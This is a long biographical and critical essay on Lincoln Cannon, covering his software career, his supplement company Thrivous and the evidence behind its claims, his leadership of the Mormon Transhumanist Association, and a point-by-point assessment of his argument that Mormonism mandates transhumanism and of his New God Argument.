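# Lincoln Cannon: technologist, Mormon transhumanist organizer and writer

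## What is Lincoln Cannon's background, and how has he earned his living?

Lincoln Cannon is an American software technologist and writer who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association (MTA) in 2006 and was its president until 2016. He and Joseph West formulated the New God Argument, a case for faith in God that starts from transhumanist assumptions. He has also led Thrivous, a company that sells dietary supplements.

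Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and restricted intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay. The organised movement came later. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in 1998. Most transhumanists are not religious and some are hostile to religion. In *Mormon Transhumanist Lincoln Cannon*, the podcaster Danaylov (2012) admitted that he had thought "Mormon transhumanism" was an oxymoron before he interviewed Cannon.

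Cannon is a member of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the LDS Church), the largest of the denominations that trace themselves to Joseph Smith, who organised his church in New York State in 1830. The LDS Church is based in Salt Lake City, Utah, and reports more than 17 million members. They accept both the Bible and the Book of Mormon, which Smith presented as his translation of an ancient American record. "Mormon" is the common name for the whole family of churches. The LDS Church has discouraged the word since 2018, but Cannon uses it freely.

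Theosis is the old Christian doctrine that human beings can become like God, or become God. Eastern Orthodox theologians teach that people can share in God's life but always remain created beings. Latter-day Saints see a much smaller difference between God and humans. They teach that God the Father has a body, that people are his spirit children, and that the faithful can grow into beings like him. The Church teaches that this happens through Christ's atonement and its own ordinances, not through engineering. Still, people who grow up expecting to become like God start out closer to transhumanism than most people do.

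### From a Mormon childhood to transhumanism

Cannon's parents began teaching him a version of theosis before his earliest memories. In *How a Mormon Kid Recognized That He's a Transhumanist*, Cannon (2017) recalls learning that everyone is a child of God with the potential to be God, and that a God worth the name would raise others rather than stand above them. He describes Christ as something people might become together, "a unified community of compassionate creators", whereas most Latter-day Saints understand Christ first as one particular person.

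Cannon's father, a computer scientist who designed software for nuclear reactors and word processors, introduced him to technology. He showed his son how to do genealogy with databases and search scripture through digital indexes, and encouraged him to write his own code. His stories about the Mormon pioneers were largely about irrigation, printing presses and stone quarries. Cannon came to see technology in scripture too, in Noah's ark, the compass God gives the Book of Mormon prophet Lehi, and the Tower of Babel, which he read as a warning against misusing technology.

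Cannon began to doubt parts of his tradition as a teenager, and he studied philosophy for a year before serving a church mission in France. Soon after he came home, his father died of cancer, which deepened both his doubts and his interest in philosophy. He asked how a God could coexist with so much suffering, and began telling people, only half jokingly, that he was "agnostic about extraterrestrial humanoid deities". He still practised his religion, for reasons that came partly from the letters of Paul and partly from William James, the American pragmatist philosopher who judged beliefs by the difference they make in practice. Cannon concluded that religion is a kind of social power, perhaps the strongest, and that people can use it for good or evil, like any other technology. He could presumably accept this conclusion at the time because it does not depend on whether any God exists.

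He then asked some close friends what a practical Mormon faith would look like. Cannon saw no reason to settle for a figurative reading of Jesus's instruction to heal the sick and raise the dead. People who pray for a sick relative still drive them to hospital, and he found no principled point at which such help should stop. The friends agreed to organise. He first proposed the name Foundation for Immortality and Resurrection Science and Technology, or FIRST.

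By his own account, Cannon came across transhumanism as a movement only after that. A friend sent him "The Law of Accelerating Returns", an essay in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technological progress speeds up because each advance supplies tools for the next. Cannon then read Kurzweil's newest book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Separately, he found Bostrom's paper on whether we live in a computer simulation through a web search. That led him to Bostrom's essays on transhumanism and to the World Transhumanist Association, which he joined. He became a founder of the MTA in 2006, the year after Kurzweil's book appeared.

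The essay is a memoir that Cannon wrote more than ten years afterwards, when he had a movement to promote. He reads his later views back into his childhood when he claims at the start that he had "implicitly" been a transhumanist since then. Plenty of children learn to code and go to church without becoming transhumanists. His later admission is more telling: he had lost the ability to believe his religious ideas "on a rational level", and transhumanism restored it. His theology therefore depends more on his view of technology than the childhood story alone would suggest.

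### Degrees and software work

Cannon earned a BA in philosophy in 1998 and an MBA in 2003, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Lincoln Cannon, MBA*. Both degrees are from Brigham Young University, which the LDS Church owns. In *About*, Cannon says he graduated with honours in philosophy and in the top tier of the business school. He also attended Exponential Medicine, an executive programme at Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil helped found.

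The list of employers is his own. He names five large companies:

- WordPerfect, which made word-processing software
- Novell, which made networking software
- Symantec, which made security software
- Merit Medical, a maker of medical devices
- Ancestry, the genealogy company

He also lists the startups Discerner, World Table, TranslatEmail and Lab Axiom, along with Thrivous, and says he worked with what would become the OS Fund, a venture fund for early-stage science and technology companies. He gives no job titles or dates for any of this work. An earlier version of the list, in the Live Forever Club's *Lincoln Cannon* of April 2019, does not include TranslatEmail or Lab Axiom, and it describes him as having worked with the OS Fund itself, which is a stronger claim.

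The sources give only an outline of what he did in these jobs. The biography that Danaylov printed in December 2012 credits him with more than fifteen years as a software engineer, internet marketer, information technologist and leader of technical teams, building web, mobile and management information systems. His paid work therefore began in about 1997 or earlier, before he had finished his first degree. Greg Kofford Books' *Lincoln Cannon*, a publisher's note on one of its contributors, gives much the same description. Biographies of this kind usually come from their subject, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Both place his presidency of the MTA in his "spare time", while he earned his living from software.

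### Thrivous

Thrivous brought Cannon's paid work closer to his transhumanism. The Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that profiles and accredits companies, dates the start of the business to 10 February 2016. Thirteen days later, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist-leaning think tank, ran Cannon's article "These Seven Nootropics are the Real Smart Drugs".

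A nootropic is a substance that people take to improve memory, focus or some other mental function. Fortune, reviewing another company's product, wrote that nootropics "supposedly" help with such things. A geroprotector is a substance that is supposed to slow ageing or protect against its effects. Thrivous (2022) used the grander term "cognitive technology" for nootropics when it announced a new formula for its sleep supplement. A few weeks later, when it announced a new anti-ageing formula, it called geroprotectors "longevity technology" (Thrivous, 2022). Cannon uses the word "technology" just as broadly when he applies it to religion.

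The first product was Clarity, a daily capsule for focus, memory and mood. On 28 October 2016 Thrivous (2016) launched Serenity, a night-time companion with L-theanine (an amino acid), magnesium and melatonin. On the same day Thrivous (2016) announced a science advisory board of four:

- Cory Funk, a bioscientist at the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle
- James Zebrack, a cardiologist in Salt Lake City
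- Jordan Roberts, a family doctor at the same hospital as Zebrack
- Michael Ferguson, a neuroscientist who was then a postdoctoral associate at Cornell University

Thrivous later added a psychologist, David Dayton. The advisers have real qualifications in relevant fields, but Clarity was already on sale when the company announced the board, so they did not vet the first formula as a board.

On August 1, 2019, Thrivous released Surge, a mix of caffeine, L-theanine and ginseng for occasional use (Thrivous, 2019). On August 11 it released Alpha, which contained ginkgo and three other ingredients and was marketed for long-term brain function (Thrivous, 2019). On August 21 it reissued Clarity with B vitamins in place of ginkgo, ginseng and L-theanine, which it had moved into the other products (Thrivous, 2019). The company said the change allowed flexibility, since some ingredients suit daily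 use and others do not, but customers who wanted everything in the old capsule now needed more than one product.

In March 2022 Thrivous added coaching in personalised medicine through a partner firm (Thrivous, 2022). Its range has since grown to seven supplements, according to its BBB profile, including Omega for the heart, Tenacity for the joints and Vitality, the geroprotector.

### The claims and the evidence

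Thrivous markets itself on science and openness. It made its fullest statement of this in the Vitality announcement, claiming that it chooses each nutrient and dose based on multiple human studies, that algorithms rank hundreds of nutrients by evidence, safety and efficacy, and that outside laboratories test both the nutrients and the finished combination. The company promised a summary of the studies and a certificate of test results for every product.

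Under the US Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company may sell a supplement without first showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it works. It doesn't need safety approval either, though it must send the agency safety information before selling an ingredient that is new to the market. It may claim that a product supports memory but not that it treats a disease. It must have evidence that the claim is truthful but need not publish that evidence, and the label must say that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. Manufacturers must follow the agency's rules on good manufacturing practice, which include testing the identity of each dietary ingredient. The label must name the ingredients, but a company can avoid disclosing individual doses by declaring a "proprietary blend" and printing only the total weight.

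Some of what Thrivous advertises is legally required, since every lawful American manufacturer follows the FDA's manufacturing rules. Printing every dose and publishing test certificates go beyond the minimum and give buyers some benefit. However, the company does not name its outside laboratories in the announcement, and it chooses and interprets the studies itself.

Thrivous also made stronger claims over time. In 2019 it said an ingredient "may" improve focus, and it ended each announcement with the FDA notice. By late 2022 it was writing that "multiple human studies show" a benefit, and it had dropped the notice from the Serenity and Vitality announcements. The Vitality studies, as Thrivous described them, concerned blood sugar, DNA damage, cell function and how well the body absorbs the ingredients, but not length of life. Although Thrivous promotes its products on its reading of the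 literature, the same announcement mistakenly lists bilberry as a source of berberine, one of the main ingredients. The usual source is barberry, an unrelated shrub.

An outside record of Clarity's label allows a closer check. HelloPharmacist's *Clarity Daily Nootropic By Thrivous Overview & Drug Interactions*, which draws on a public database of supplement labels, confirms that a two-capsule serving of the B-vitamin formula contained 600 mg of extract from *Bacopa monnieri*, a wetland herb used in traditional Indian medicine. The doses of rhodiola (another herb) and zinc also match Thrivous's 2019 announcement exactly. But Thrivous announced 150 mg of bacosides, the compounds by which makers grade the extract, while the label lists them as 20% of the extract, or 120 mg. Either one figure is wrong or the two describe different batches.

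Bacopa probably improves memory somewhat in healthy adults. A 2022 review, *Pharmacological attributes of Bacopa monnieri extract*, describes a trial in which Stough and colleagues randomly assigned 46 healthy adults to a Bacopa extract or a placebo. After twelve weeks at 320 mg, the Bacopa group did better on verbal learning, memory and the early stages of information processing. *Nutraceutical, Nutritional and Phytotherapeutic Interventions for Neuropsychiatric Disorders Associated with Intellectual Disability* summarises a 2026 network meta-analysis (a method that pools many trials and compares several treatments at once), which found that Bacopa may help with some kinds of memory, more so at higher doses, but made no significant difference to attention or processing speed.

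The trials are also small, and their results vary. *Efficacy of Bacopa monnieri (Linn.) on Cognitive Function*, the protocol for a new trial, reports that most studies used 300 to 320 mg and very few compared doses. It also cites a Cochrane review of Bacopa in people with dementia or mild impairment, which found a high risk of bias and trials of mostly 30 to 40 people. *A systematic review of the safety and efficacy on cognitive function* covered 21 studies of herbal and nutritional medicines in older adults and rated only one, a trial of a Bacopa formulation, at low risk of bias throughout. In that trial, 30 participants took the product or a placebo for eight weeks, and the Bacopa group improved on a short standard test of mental function.

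Thrivous's specific claim in 2019 that Bacopa at this dose "may increase memory" is therefore fair, but the general claim in the same announcement, of "high levels of evidence for notable effect", is too strong for this ingredient. Clarity's 600 mg is about twice the usual trial dose, but extracts differ in strength, so milligrams alone don't show which dose is stronger. Trials of a single herb also don't test the whole capsule, and the company's announcements mention no trial of Clarity. The formula has since changed again. Entrepreneur's shop listing, *Clarity Daily Nootropic Supplement*, shows L-theanine back in the capsule and a branded Bacopa extract, but gives no dose for either.

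### His present role

It is not quite clear whether Cannon still runs Thrivous. Company announcements from 2016 to November 2022 identify him as chief executive. The last firm evidence that he held the title is a BBB profile from about 2025, a date inferred from its count of nine years in business. His website lists Thrivous among startups where he "has worked", which could describe a current or past job. He still had a commercial tie to the company in 2026, as the version of his 2017 essay that he updated on 27 July 2026 names Thrivous as a sponsor and offers readers half off a first order. It is even harder to judge how much of his income Thrivous has provided, because its announcements give no sales figures.

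## How did he found and lead the Mormon Transhumanist Association?

Cannon dates the founding of the MTA to 3 March 2006. The anthropologist Jon Bialecki (2025), in *The Mormon Archive's First Ten Thousand Years*, counts fourteen founders. Most were Brigham Young University graduates living around Provo, Utah, who had studied subjects such as philosophy, music and linguistics but gone to work for Utah's technology companies. They found one another in internet chat rooms. In a talk to the MTA, *Doubt, hope, and speculation*, Bialecki (2016) said he understood that the group had begun as a reading group on American pragmatism, which fits Cannon's interest in William James. Carl Youngblood, another founder, met Cannon through Bryan Johnson, the entrepreneur who later started the OS Fund, according to The Good Men Project, an online magazine that interviewed four MTA leaders in 2017.

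The founders suspected that God meant people to fulfill some of Joseph Smith's prophecies through engineering. Once they discovered transhumanism, they saw no need to invent their own philosophy. The constitution they adopted in May 2006 includes a Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation and the Transhumanist Declaration, a statement on the ethics of technology that secular transhumanists wrote in the 1990s. In July the MTA became an affiliate of the World Transhumanist Association.

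All members agree to support the *Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation* (2006), which now has six points. They call themselves disciples of the gospel of Jesus Christ, which they consider compatible with many other religions and philosophies, and aim to become "compassionate creators". They seek exaltation, the Mormon term for becoming like God, for people, communities and their environments. The fourth point, which the MTA reprints in *What is the Purpose of Mormon Transhumanism?*, is that scientific knowledge and technological power are "among the means ordained of God" for achieving exaltation, including resurrection and immortality. Members also accept a duty to use technology wisely and prepare for its risks, and promise others friendship and practical help.

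Members may interpret the creed in their own way, and Cannon told The Good Men Project that broad support for it is enough, whether or not a person is Mormon.

The opening point about discipleship was a late addition to the Affirmation. A copy in Technoccult's *Mormon Transhumanist Association* (2011) starts with exaltation. The MTA amended the text on 29 February 2016, just before Cannon gave up the presidency. The new first point calls on members to "fully immerse our bodies and minds in the role of Christ", a phrase Cannon had already published in *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?* (2015). The amendment put his unusual understanding of Christ, as a role that people can share, into the constitution.

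The MTA's relations with secular transhumanists were sometimes difficult. In his *Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association*, Cannon records that its affiliation with Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, ended in April 2010 and resumed in October, but he gives no reason. Bialecki reports that Humanity+ broke it off, allegedly because the MTA was religious, and took the group back after a change of leadership. The MTA remained connected to the wider movement, and in the same year it hosted two prominent transhumanists, Max More and James Hughes, at a conference on transhumanism and spirituality.

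### Ten years as president

By Cannon's count, the MTA had 29 members in 2006 and 104 in 2010. In those years it was mostly introducing itself. It presented its ideas in August 2006 at Sunstone, an independent Mormon symposium, and had the cover story of Sunstone's magazine in March 2007. It returned to Sunstone in 2008 to present the New God Argument. It also met secular transhumanists in the virtual world Second Life, where it rented space on a Mormon island in May 2008 but had been evicted by July.

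Membership grew faster in 2012, rising from 133 to 241. That year the MTA held its first annual conference, started a YouTube channel and contributed essays to a book on Mormon thought and engineering. The conferences later had two main speakers, one for religion and one for transhumanism.

| Year | Members | Main speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 241 | Cannon, and Giulio Prisco, an Italian technology consultant |
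| 2013 | 365 | Richard Bushman, a biographer of Joseph Smith, and Aubrey de Grey, who researches ageing |
| 2014 | 478 | Adam Miller, a Mormon philosopher, and Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist designer |
| 2015 | 562 | Kristine Haglund, who edited the Mormon journal Dialogue, and Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer and nanotechnology researcher |
| 2016 | 631 | Rosalynde Welch, a Mormon scholar, and Eric Steinhart, a philosopher |

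Attracting these speakers was an achievement for a group of a few hundred people. Bushman is one of the best-known historians of Mormonism and had little to gain from appearing beside de Grey. The New Yorker covered the 2016 meeting, held in Provo's public library. The passage reprinted in RealClearReligion's *The Mormon Transhumanist Movement* (2016) mentions talks entitled "Zion as Superorganism" and "The Infinite Resurrection". Cannon (2016), in *The New Yorker on Mormon Transhumanism*, reported that the article was the third most popular on the magazine's website on the day it appeared.

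The membership figures come from the MTA itself and probably overstate how many people were active. Gregory Smith (2018), in *What is Mormon Transhumanism? And is it Mormon?*, a critique of Cannon's theology, notes that the MTA's website reported 591 members in July 2016 and named 376 of them. That total is consistent with Cannon's figures for 2015 and 2016. But according to Smith, only about 14% of members answered the MTA's 2014 survey, which is fewer than seventy people based on Cannon's figure for that year.

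Of those who answered, 62% belonged to the LDS Church. Some 59% believed in God, 21% were agnostic and 13% were atheist. On social policy, 53% were progressive and only 20% conservative, which is very unusual for a group with roots in Utah Mormonism, but they split almost evenly on economic policy. The year before, 68% had been theists, and the MTA remarked that its non-theist share was growing. With so few replies, the nine-point drop could be due to chance. Smith asks how an organisation can stand for Mormon ideas when about 40% of its members do not affirm that God exists. The question is fair, but the survey is too small to establish that figure for the whole membership.

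### After Cannon's presidency

Christopher Bradford succeeded Cannon as president in March 2016, and in November the MTA appointed Blaire Ostler as chief executive. Ostler, a bisexual woman, told The Good Men Project that she had hesitated to join because white men dominated the group. Cannon said the appointment was partly meant to broaden the membership. He joked that they had tried to recruit a Black Jewish woman and "had to settle on a white but at least got a woman". Ostler wanted a curriculum of short lessons for people without a philosophy or computer science degree, and a regular social event for families.

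The biography printed with Cannon's history of the MTA also lists him as a founder and board member of the Christian Transhumanist Association, but gives no details of his work there. Bialecki describes Christian transhumanists as "effectively, Protestant", so the association could reach believers who wouldn't join a Mormon one.

The MTA kept growing without him. Bialecki puts its membership at more than a thousand by 2020, which is still the most recent figure. It had gained over ninety members a year since 2016, slightly more than in Cannon's last two years. In *News & Podcasts* (2021) the MTA announced a board of advisers made up of former directors.

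Some of the early figures are still involved. In May 2025 members elected Bradford, Steven Christiansen and Joseph West, Cannon's partner on the New God Argument, as directors, according to the MTA's *2025 Director Election Results*. That December Christiansen replaced Matt Gardner as vice president while also running the Provo chapter until it had a new leader, the MTA reported in *Steven Christiansen appointed Global Vice President & COO* (2025).

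### What Bialecki found

Most of what outsiders know about the MTA comes from Bialecki, who is neither a Mormon nor a transhumanist. He had studied charismatic evangelicals in California. In the spring of 2015 he asked the MTA's board for permission to do participant observation, the anthropologist's method of joining in a group's activities while recording what its members say and do. He could not study the MTA by living in one place, because it exists in online forums, podcasts, monthly meetings and conferences, and in its members' conversations with their families and congregations.

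The anthropologist Bialecki presented his first findings at the MTA's own conference in 2016. He said the group was "always transhumanist to Mormons and always Mormon to transhumanists", and that its members switched between the two vocabularies much as bilingual people switch languages. He also defended the MTA against a doctoral student in American studies who had cited it as an example of transhumanism's patriarchal thinking. He replied that women sat on its board and that many members sympathised with the campaign to ordain women in the LDS Church. Bialecki had reason to be kind to the group because he depended on it for access, and he admitted to "obvious sympathies". His reply is still better evidence than the student's claim, because he had talked to the members and she had mainly read texts.

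Bialecki's book from this research, *Machines for Making Gods* (2022), is mainly about speculation. Nineteenth-century Mormons speculated freely about where God lives and how resurrection works. Church leaders needed this speculation to explain the new cosmos Joseph Smith had left them, but they also feared it could split the church. Bialecki thinks the MTA has revived the habit with new technical material. He said in *Mormon Transhumanism*, an episode of the podcast Scholars & Saints, that people who are both Mormons and transhumanists begin to ask questions that neither group was asking. His example is "queer polygamy", an attempt by Ostler and others to reimagine plural marriage as a sacred bond that does not depend on gender or on men's authority.

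In the book, Bialecki finds that the MTA relieves some of the social pressure on people who lose their faith in heavily Mormon parts of the American West. A member can doubt a great deal and still belong to something Mormon. *Mormon Transhumanists*, a review of the book in Dialogue, adds that some members joined because they were unhappy with the LDS Church's record on race, women and gay people, rather than because technology attracted them. They found a more progressive form of their religion in the MTA. The reviewer praises Bialecki's treatment of gender and sexuality but wishes he had written more about race, and complains that his heavy use of French theory will put many readers off.

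Bialecki's 2025 article is about what religion adds to transhumanism. Latter-day Saints perform baptisms on behalf of dead ancestors, whom they identify through an enormous genealogical archive, and a baptism counts only if someone records it properly. Bialecki believes this practice has shaped how Mormon transhumanists imagine resurrection. Some of them, including programmers at Ancestry, one of Cannon's former employers, speculate about using genealogical and genetic records to simulate their ancestors. They tend to accept that such a simulation would be the ancestor, not a copy. Secular transhumanists rarely care about raising all the dead. Kurzweil has collected material to recreate his father but has had mixed feelings about bringing back even his mother.

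This is good evidence that Mormon transhumanism is more than secular transhumanism with scripture added. It is weaker evidence of how many members think this way, since Bialecki reports conversations and gives no counts.

Cannon appears in this research as a leading voice among several. On the podcast, Bialecki called him one of the MTA's "more articulate spokespeople" and introduced his own summary of the movement as "the poor man's Lincoln Cannon". Bialecki also took the title of the book's opening chapter, "Children of God would try to play God", from Cannon's 2015 article.

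### Does Mormonism mandate transhumanism?

Cannon's boldest claim for the movement is that a person can be a transhumanist without being a Mormon, but cannot be a Mormon without being a transhumanist, at least implicitly. He first made it in a blog post and set it out formally at the end of the 2015 article. He starts from four premises:

1. God commands people to use ordained means, which are means that God has appointed, to take part in his work.
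2. Science and technology are among those means.
3. God's work is to help people attain Godhood.
4. A glorified, immortal body is an essential attribute of Godhood.

Cannon concludes from the first two premises that God commands people to use science and technology in his work. He adds the third to conclude that God commands them to use these tools to help each other attain Godhood. He then adds the fourth to conclude that God commands them to use science and technology to help each other attain glorified, immortal bodies. Cannon says this is both a religious command and a description of what transhumanists are trying to do.

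He supports every premise with scripture. For the second premise, he cites the Book of Mormon, in which God has the prophet Nephi build a ship and gives his family a compass, the Liahona, to guide them to the promised land. He also cites two passages from the Doctrine and Covenants, a collection of revelations given mostly to Joseph Smith. In one, God tells people to study everything from astronomy to politics, and in the other, he promises them knowledge of the laws of the physical world.

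Smith, a believing Latter-day Saint who works in medicine, went through these citations in Interpreter, a journal of Mormon scholarship. He points out that God showed Nephi how to build the ship, and that Nephi says he did not build it "after the manner of men". The Liahona appeared ready-made outside the family's tent, and it worked when they had faith and stopped when they grew lazy. No Nephite later improved either design. In the first of the two revelations, people study in order to preach, and in the second, the knowledge comes through the Holy Ghost, with no mention of research.

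Smith is right about the Liahona but goes too far when he says that Nephi used no human technology "at all". In the chapter that Cannon cites, Nephi asks God where to find ore, makes a bellows out of animal skins, and smelts the metal for his own tools. So people do some of the engineering in this story. But God commanded Nephi to build this particular ship, and Cannon cites no scripture in which God commands life extension.

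Smith's more general complaint is that Cannon never explains which technologies God wants and which he would oppose. Smith imagines a device that controls the brain so that nobody can sin. In LDS teaching, God cast Satan out of heaven for wanting to take away people's freedom to choose, so he would presumably oppose such a device even though its purpose seems holy. Cannon knows that God would not approve of everything. Elsewhere in the article he says that tools are neither good nor evil in themselves, and he worries about engineered diseases and hostile superintelligence. But his formal argument has no premise that separates the approved technologies from the rest, so it cannot move from a claim about technology in general to one about the particular technologies transhumanists want.

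Smith's strongest objection is to the last conclusion. Latter-day Saints believe that Christ has already secured everyone's resurrection, so Smith calls immortality "a done deal". People's remaining tasks are to repent, accept the church's ordinances and keep their promises to God. Cannon had a possible answer in his footnotes, where he cites Brigham Young, Joseph Smith's successor, on a future "ordinance of resurrection" that people might perform. However, an ordinance is a rite that depends on authority from God and does not require scientific work.

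The last step of Cannon's argument also does not follow from its four premises, although he insists that his reasoning is valid. If a coach orders her players to use the gym to help each other become complete footballers, and a complete footballer must be able to read the game, it does not follow that she has ordered them to learn to read the game in the gym. Similarly, technology could help people towards Godhood by spreading scripture or curing disease, while their immortal bodies came from Christ.

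The MTA's reply depends on the word "among" in its Affirmation. Ryan Fairchild, reviewing Bialecki's book in Wayfare's *Charitable Cyborgs*, worried that transhumanists make technology sacred and neglect the work of becoming more loving. A commenter signing as Carl, evidently Carl Youngblood, answered that the Affirmation calls science and technology only "among" the ordained means, and that they are not enough without faith, hope, love and other virtues. This is a good answer to Fairchild, who accepted most of it. It does not help much against Smith, because "among" was already in Cannon's second premise when Smith attacked it. If technology is only one of several means, it is also easier to believe that God has reserved resurrection for another means.

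It is unclear whether Cannon has replied directly to Smith. He had already answered critics who compared the MTA to the builders of the Tower of Babel, writing that "Ethical progress is not Babel". That again leaves open which progress is ethical. In *Mormon Transhumanism* (2022), his restatement of the 2015 article, he still writes that learning to be compassionate creators is "essential to Mormonism".

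A more modest version of the argument holds up. Cannon has shown that his religion allows transhumanism and even encourages it somewhat, but not that his religion requires it. Smith grants that God wants people to use technology to help each other towards Godhood, and gives printed scripture, air travel and video calls as examples. The LDS Church uses databases and barcodes in its work for the dead. A Latter-day Saint can reasonably see medicine, and perhaps longer life, as part of the same effort.

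### The LDS Church's position

The MTA has no affiliation with the LDS Church, as Bialecki noted in a 2019 post for the anthropology blog CASTAC. The Good Men Project reported in 2017 that the Church had received requests for a statement on the MTA but had not made one. The Church has a history of disciplining members who publicly express unorthodox views. Cannon knew of no one it had disciplined for transhumanism, though he might not have heard, because the Church keeps such proceedings confidential. Some MTA members do have a troubled relationship with the Church, but Bialecki lists the causes as sexuality, race and the Church's account of its own history.

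The MTA has come closest to direct conflict with the Church over the association's name. It kept the word "Mormon" after Russell M. Nelson, then the Church's president, told members in August 2018 to stop using it. According to Bialecki, the reasons included the MTA's legal status as a nonprofit, Joseph Smith's own use of the word, and concern that a change might make members of other churches descended from Smith's feel excluded.

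## What has he written, and does his New God Argument work?

Cannon started his blog on 15 October 2005, less than five months before the founding of the MTA, and he still writes it. Many of his articles for other websites began as posts there. Exactly twenty years after the first post, Cannon announced in *Archive* (2025) a printed collection of his writing from 2005 to 2008. It has more than five hundred pages, with a foreword by Christopher Bradford, an afterword by Joseph West and an introduction by LincGPT, an AI program that Cannon calls his "cybernetic extension". A year later he released a second volume of about the same length, covering 2009 to 2011. He self-published both and sells them through Amazon. He also self-published *The Consolation* in print in 2022, eight years after the MTA put it online. It is a variation on the 1844 sermon in which Joseph Smith taught that God was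 once a man.

His other main works are chapters in edited books. Cannon's *Publications* lists three chapters he co-wrote for *Parallels and Convergences* (2012), a book on Mormon thought and engineering that Richard Bushman co-edited. One of them, written with West, was the first printed version of the New God Argument. Cannon's 2017 chapter argues that Mormonism mandates transhumanism. His 2019 chapter, in a handbook of transhumanism, presents religious transhumanists as an example of where religion may be heading. His 2022 chapter revises the 2015 article from *Theology and Science*.

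The 2015 article is the only one of these works that clearly went through peer review. It came out of a talk Cannon gave in 2014 at a conference on religion and transhumanism in Piedmont, California. Ted Peters, a theologian who edited the journal, also spoke there and invited him to submit a paper. By Cannon's account, the reviewer asked for some wording changes and fuller footnotes, and almost everything else stayed the same. Nothing in that account suggests the review tested the argument itself. Peters later co-edited the 2022 book.

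The New God Argument also began as a talk. In *Evolution of the New God Argument*, Cannon (2019) recalls that he, West and Bradford finished it the evening before they presented it to about fifty people at Sunstone in August 2008. He presented a shorter version to the Society for Mormon Philosophy and Theology in 2010. Cannon, a software engineer, numbers the versions of the argument and reached 4.0 in July 2026.

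In *The New God Argument Begins*, Bradford, West and Cannon (2008) told the Sunstone audience that they had first written it for atheists. They wanted to show that assumptions many secular people already hold lead to trust in beings who could count as gods. They had in mind Joseph Smith's God, who was once like us and organises worlds under existing natural laws. They had no interest in defending a God who makes everything out of nothing.

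### Bostrom's simulation argument

Half of the New God Argument comes from Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail. A very advanced civilization could then simulate its own ancestors. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take at most about 10<sup>36</sup> operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10<sup>42</sup> every second. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to that stage, $f_I$ the fraction of survivors interested in running such simulations, and $N_I$ the average number that each interested civilization runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

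$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P f_I N_I}{f_P f_I N_I + 1}$$

Suppose one civilization in a thousand survives long enough to be able to simulate histories like its own, one survivor in a thousand is interested in doing so, and each of those runs a billion simulations. There would be a thousand simulated histories for every original one, and about 99.9% of people would live in simulations. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations survive that long, almost none of the survivors run these simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. The last possibility depends on a principle of indifference. If 99.9% of people like you live in simulations, and you have no information about which group you belong to, you should be 99.9% confident that you live in one.

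Bostrom suggests dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three possibilities. Cannon instead trusts that the first two are false, which leaves the third. In *Criticisms*, he reports that the Mormon theologian Blake Ostler called him insane for believing it.

Cannon also replaces "simulate" with "create", to cover other ways of making a world. In 2008 Bradford and colleagues gave the example of terraforming, which means engineering a planet to support life. The argument for a creator is less credible for these other methods than for simulations. Simulations could vastly outnumber original histories because they take so few resources to run, and the people inside might have no way to tell they were in one. Engineering a real planet takes a lot of resources, and its inhabitants could find traces of the work in the rocks.

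### Version 4.0, step by step

Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, divides the argument into four parts:

1. The Courage Assumption is that our civilization probably will not become extinct before it evolves into a superhuman civilization.
2. The Compassion Argument starts with a three-way premise. Either we probably will become extinct first, or we probably will centralize power once we are superhuman, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are. Cannon then assumes that we probably will decentralize power. With extinction and centralization ruled out, he concludes that superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.
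3. The Creation Argument has the same form. Either we probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilization we probably will not create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world. Cannon assumes that we probably will create many such worlds, which he calls the Fecundity Assumption. He concludes that a superhuman civilization probably created ours.
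4. The God Conclusion joins the two results: superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are, and one of them probably created our world.

The centralized outcome in the second part is a singleton, a single agent or body with decisive power over the whole civilization.

Cannon claims to have proved that if people trust in humanity's superhuman potential, they should also trust in something that "may qualify as God". He insists that this doesn't prove that God exists. He admits that each assumption may be false, but says that we may have practical and moral reasons to trust it anyway. The 2008 talk used the example of an asteroid due to destroy all life on Earth in five years. Most people would start working on a way to deflect it before they knew whether they could, and their confidence might help them succeed.

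Version 4.0 does not define "superhuman", which makes the Courage Assumption hard to judge. In the 2008 version, a civilization could count as "advanced" by curing cancer or ending hunger. It is fairly easy to believe that we will survive long enough to cure cancer, but a civilization that has only cured cancer cannot create worlds. The less Cannon requires of a superhuman civilization, the more plausible the Courage Assumption becomes and the less plausible the Fecundity Assumption.

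### How the Compassion Argument changed

The speakers at Sunstone gave three reasons to expect kindness from an advanced civilization. First, any such civilization within reach could have stopped our progress, as a person could destroy an anthill, and none has. Second, humans had gone from spears to nuclear bombs, while their best body armour could stop only some bullets. If a weapon that could destroy the planet ever cost a few dollars, a civilization would need to be much kinder than ours to survive. Third, creators would suspect that they had creators of their own, and would treat us as they hoped to be treated.

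In *New God Argument Version 2.0*, Cannon (2010) kept only the argument about weapons. In *New God Argument Version 3.0*, Cannon (2014) instead proposed that posthumans would cultivate compassion by connecting with the experiences of the beings they created. A year later he went back to destructive capacity but no longer compared it with defence. He then specified that this capacity would be decentralized, and in 2019 he broadened it to "decentralized power". Version 4.0 adds the singleton as the explicit alternative.

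Cannon lists nine older formulations and calls them "weaker special cases" of the new one. He is right about most of the later ones, which differ mainly in wording. But a special case should follow from the general claim, and neither the argument about creators who have creators nor the 2014 argument about shared experience follows from anything in version 4.0. Both were about how powerful beings treat the weak, while decentralization is about what happens when many agents have power, and people in a created world have no power over their creators.

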